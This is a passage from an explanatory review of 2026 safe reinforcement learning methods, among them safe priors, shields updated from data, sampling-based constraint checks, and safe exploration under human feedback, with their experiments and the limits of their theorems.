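SOOPER also stayed within budget under noise that violated the Gaussian assumption, in a test that added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1. The prior had been trained without these disturbances but was conservative enough to handle them.

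The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The computer sent 60 commands per second, and both the commands and the position measurements arrived with delays. The prior came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. It also improved safely in a second experiment, where the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

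Hitting a tyre added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at twice the speed added four times the cost. Leaving the track area also added to the cost. With a budget above zero, the car could therefore touch tyres and still satisfy the constraint. The published curves, which are averages over the five repetitions, support the claim that the car learned within its budget, but they don't show that it never hit anything.

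The prior also speeds up learning. In one simulated task, the goal was half as large as the one the prior had been trained on. SOOPER learned faster than a variant that simply braked when it detected danger. Agents that had to learn their ambitious policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

### When safety depends entirely on the starting policy

SOOPER can use its model to decide when the prior policy should take over, but it can't repair an unsafe prior. Running the prior many times would test it, but any failure during testing would be an unsafe episode.

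*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) depends even more on the starting policy. The agent collects data only with this policy, which is assumed to stay in safe states, and learns values that favour similar actions. The policy doesn't need to achieve high reward, but it must be random enough to explore. If the assumption holds, the agent visits no unsafe states while collecting data, and it needs no confidence set or cost estimate.

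Finding such a policy is the difficult part. The policy can imitate a trusted controller or a set of safe recordings. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that imitating recordings does not strictly guarantee safety, because the policy may still give some probability to unsafe behaviour. When they use recordings, they therefore train only on those and do not let the policy collect new data.

### Testing a policy on many possible worlds

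In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out that earlier methods prove safety for the worst plausible dynamics but lose that guarantee by replacing the worst case with a heuristic when they run. They propose an algorithm that randomly draws a finite number of possible dynamics and allows only policies that stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. Their theorem covers this calculation, which a computer can carry out in principle.

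With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm trims each sample to fit the current confidence set, so more policies pass the test.

Of these policies, the agent considers those that would collect a minimum amount of information and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If the permitted policy with the highest estimated reward already meets this minimum, the agent doesn't need to explore further. It stops exploring when no permitted policy would meet the minimum.

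The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within budget and the final policy is nearly optimal among safe policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Unlike SOOPER's theorem, it does not bound the total reward lost during learning.

The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a norm bound of 2 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula requires at least 14,000 samples for four state variables and 41 million for eight. These figures leave out a term that grows the closer the samples must be to the true dynamics. They must be very close, because in an episode of 100 steps with costs up to 1, four state variables and noise of 0.1, an error of just 0.000005 in the dynamics requires cutting the budget by 1.

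Vignola and colleagues used far fewer samples than this. Their algorithm, using Gaussian processes, stayed within budget in every episode of five runs on each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which used its first three or five episodes only to explore.

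For a real race car, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the random samples. The car's input had 45 numbers, including five past measurements. Starting from recorded real driving, the method improved its reward and stayed within budget in three repetitions, while the version that used only the average had higher collision costs. Both comparisons suggest that checking several models helps. But the theorem requires a sample close to the truth, and nobody can confirm that one of a few trained networks is close enough.

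### Shields that change as data arrive

A shield can also protect an ordinary learning algorithm, but it has to learn which actions to block if it isn't given a model of the risks.

In the August 2026 study by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It counts how often each outcome occurs and updates the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally permits an action only if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

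Suppose the data are consistent with an action's risk being between 10% and 30%, and the tolerated risk is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. The cautious shield isn't always safer in practice. In a simulation where one aircraft had to avoid another, the cautious shield kept the agent on the first route that looked acceptable, even when a safer one might have existed.

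To avoid getting stuck, the agent chooses a random action in 5% of steps and ignores the shield in those steps. The method therefore reduces danger during training but does not provide strict safety. When the agent had to obey the shield in these steps too, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The default probability estimates also have no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tested estimates that have one, but these needed more data and sometimes remained too imprecise.

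The interval between updates had very different effects in the two environments: the gravity well described earlier, and one where the agent has to get past a predator. The table shows the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies, over 100 repetitions.

| Episodes between updates | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe | Predator: reward | Predator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
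| 250 | −2.32 | 0.0% | −10.74 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 12.92 | 8.2% | 6.06 | 4.0% |

How far the shield looks ahead can matter even more. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the same as without a shield, and in none when it looked ahead 100 steps.

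### Testing a shield on fresh data

An agent that searches its data for a large safe region tends to pick one whose danger it has underestimated, as in the earlier example of the 20 toxic drugs. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using one set of data to find a region and another to test it.

The algorithm searches for a region in which the agent can remain for a given number of steps with high probability. It works backwards from the last step, using the lowest plausible probability of staying inside. If the region passes the same calculation on fresh data, it becomes the new shield.

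The confidence level applies to one test of one region, so repeated updates need further precautions. The fresh data must also come from a policy fixed in advance, so the agent can't use its latest shield while collecting them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe repeated updates that reuse data as a practical template motivated by the theory, and their theorem doesn't cover them.

They tested the shield on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run counted as fully safe if the car never left the permitted range of positions and speeds in 4,000 training steps. The table gives results for two learning algorithms: DQN, which uses a neural network, and SARSA, here with a linear model.

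| Algorithm | Fully safe runs, no shield | Fully safe runs, with shield | Runs that reached the goal, no shield | Runs that reached the goal, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

This is a clear improvement, though 30 runs are too few to confirm a very low failure rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this car because its moves are deterministic and can end in infinitely many places, which a linear MDP with the 108 features used here can't represent exactly. The experiment also used a confidence margin tuned separately from the levels in the theorem.

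### Safe exploration from people's judgments

When developers train a language model to be helpful and harmless, no instrument can measure how harmful its answers are, so they often rely on people's opinions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, November 2026) require every policy used in training to meet the harmlessness limits, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries only to learn which changes help.

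People answer two kinds of question. For a single response, they say whether it is harmless enough. For a pair, they say which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. The algorithm turns the share of each answer into a number, using an assumed formula for how judgments depend on quality. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Use the judgments of single responses to estimate how far the current policy is inside each limit, and subtract a margin of error.
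2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. Use the paired judgments to estimate which directions improve helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. Move in a direction that improves helpfulness, but steer away from any limit that is close. Keep the step small enough that no distance to a limit shrinks by more than half.

With high probability, all the policies stay within the limits on expected harmlessness. An individual response can still be harmful, because the limits apply to the average over all responses. The algorithm needs a safe starting policy, known bounds on how sharply a policy can change with its parameters, and the correct formula for people's judgments. The formula is especially hard to check in practice, because people's judgments may not follow any simple one.

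For a policy with d adjustable parameters and a target error of ε, the number of judgments is of order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 8 and ε = 0.1, that is about 330 billion, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues tested their method with simulated evaluators on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three harmlessness limits. None of its policies broke a limit in ten runs at either of two noise levels. About two-thirds of the policies from a primal-dual method broke at least one limit, although that method came closer to the best reward.

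They also adjusted eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using simulated judgments based on scores from two other models. Over three runs, average helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy was estimated to exceed the limit. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were estimated to exceed it. A full run of 300 updates used about 157 million simulated judgments, far fewer than the theorem suggests but far too many to collect from people.

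The tested version of the algorithm can't have used the theorem's margin of error. For the artificial problem, the printed formula with the standard logistic model of judgments gives a margin of more than 1,000 on a quantity that can't exceed 6.7. The starting policy was only 0.26 to 0.52 inside its limits, so the algorithm could not have certified even its first step with that margin.
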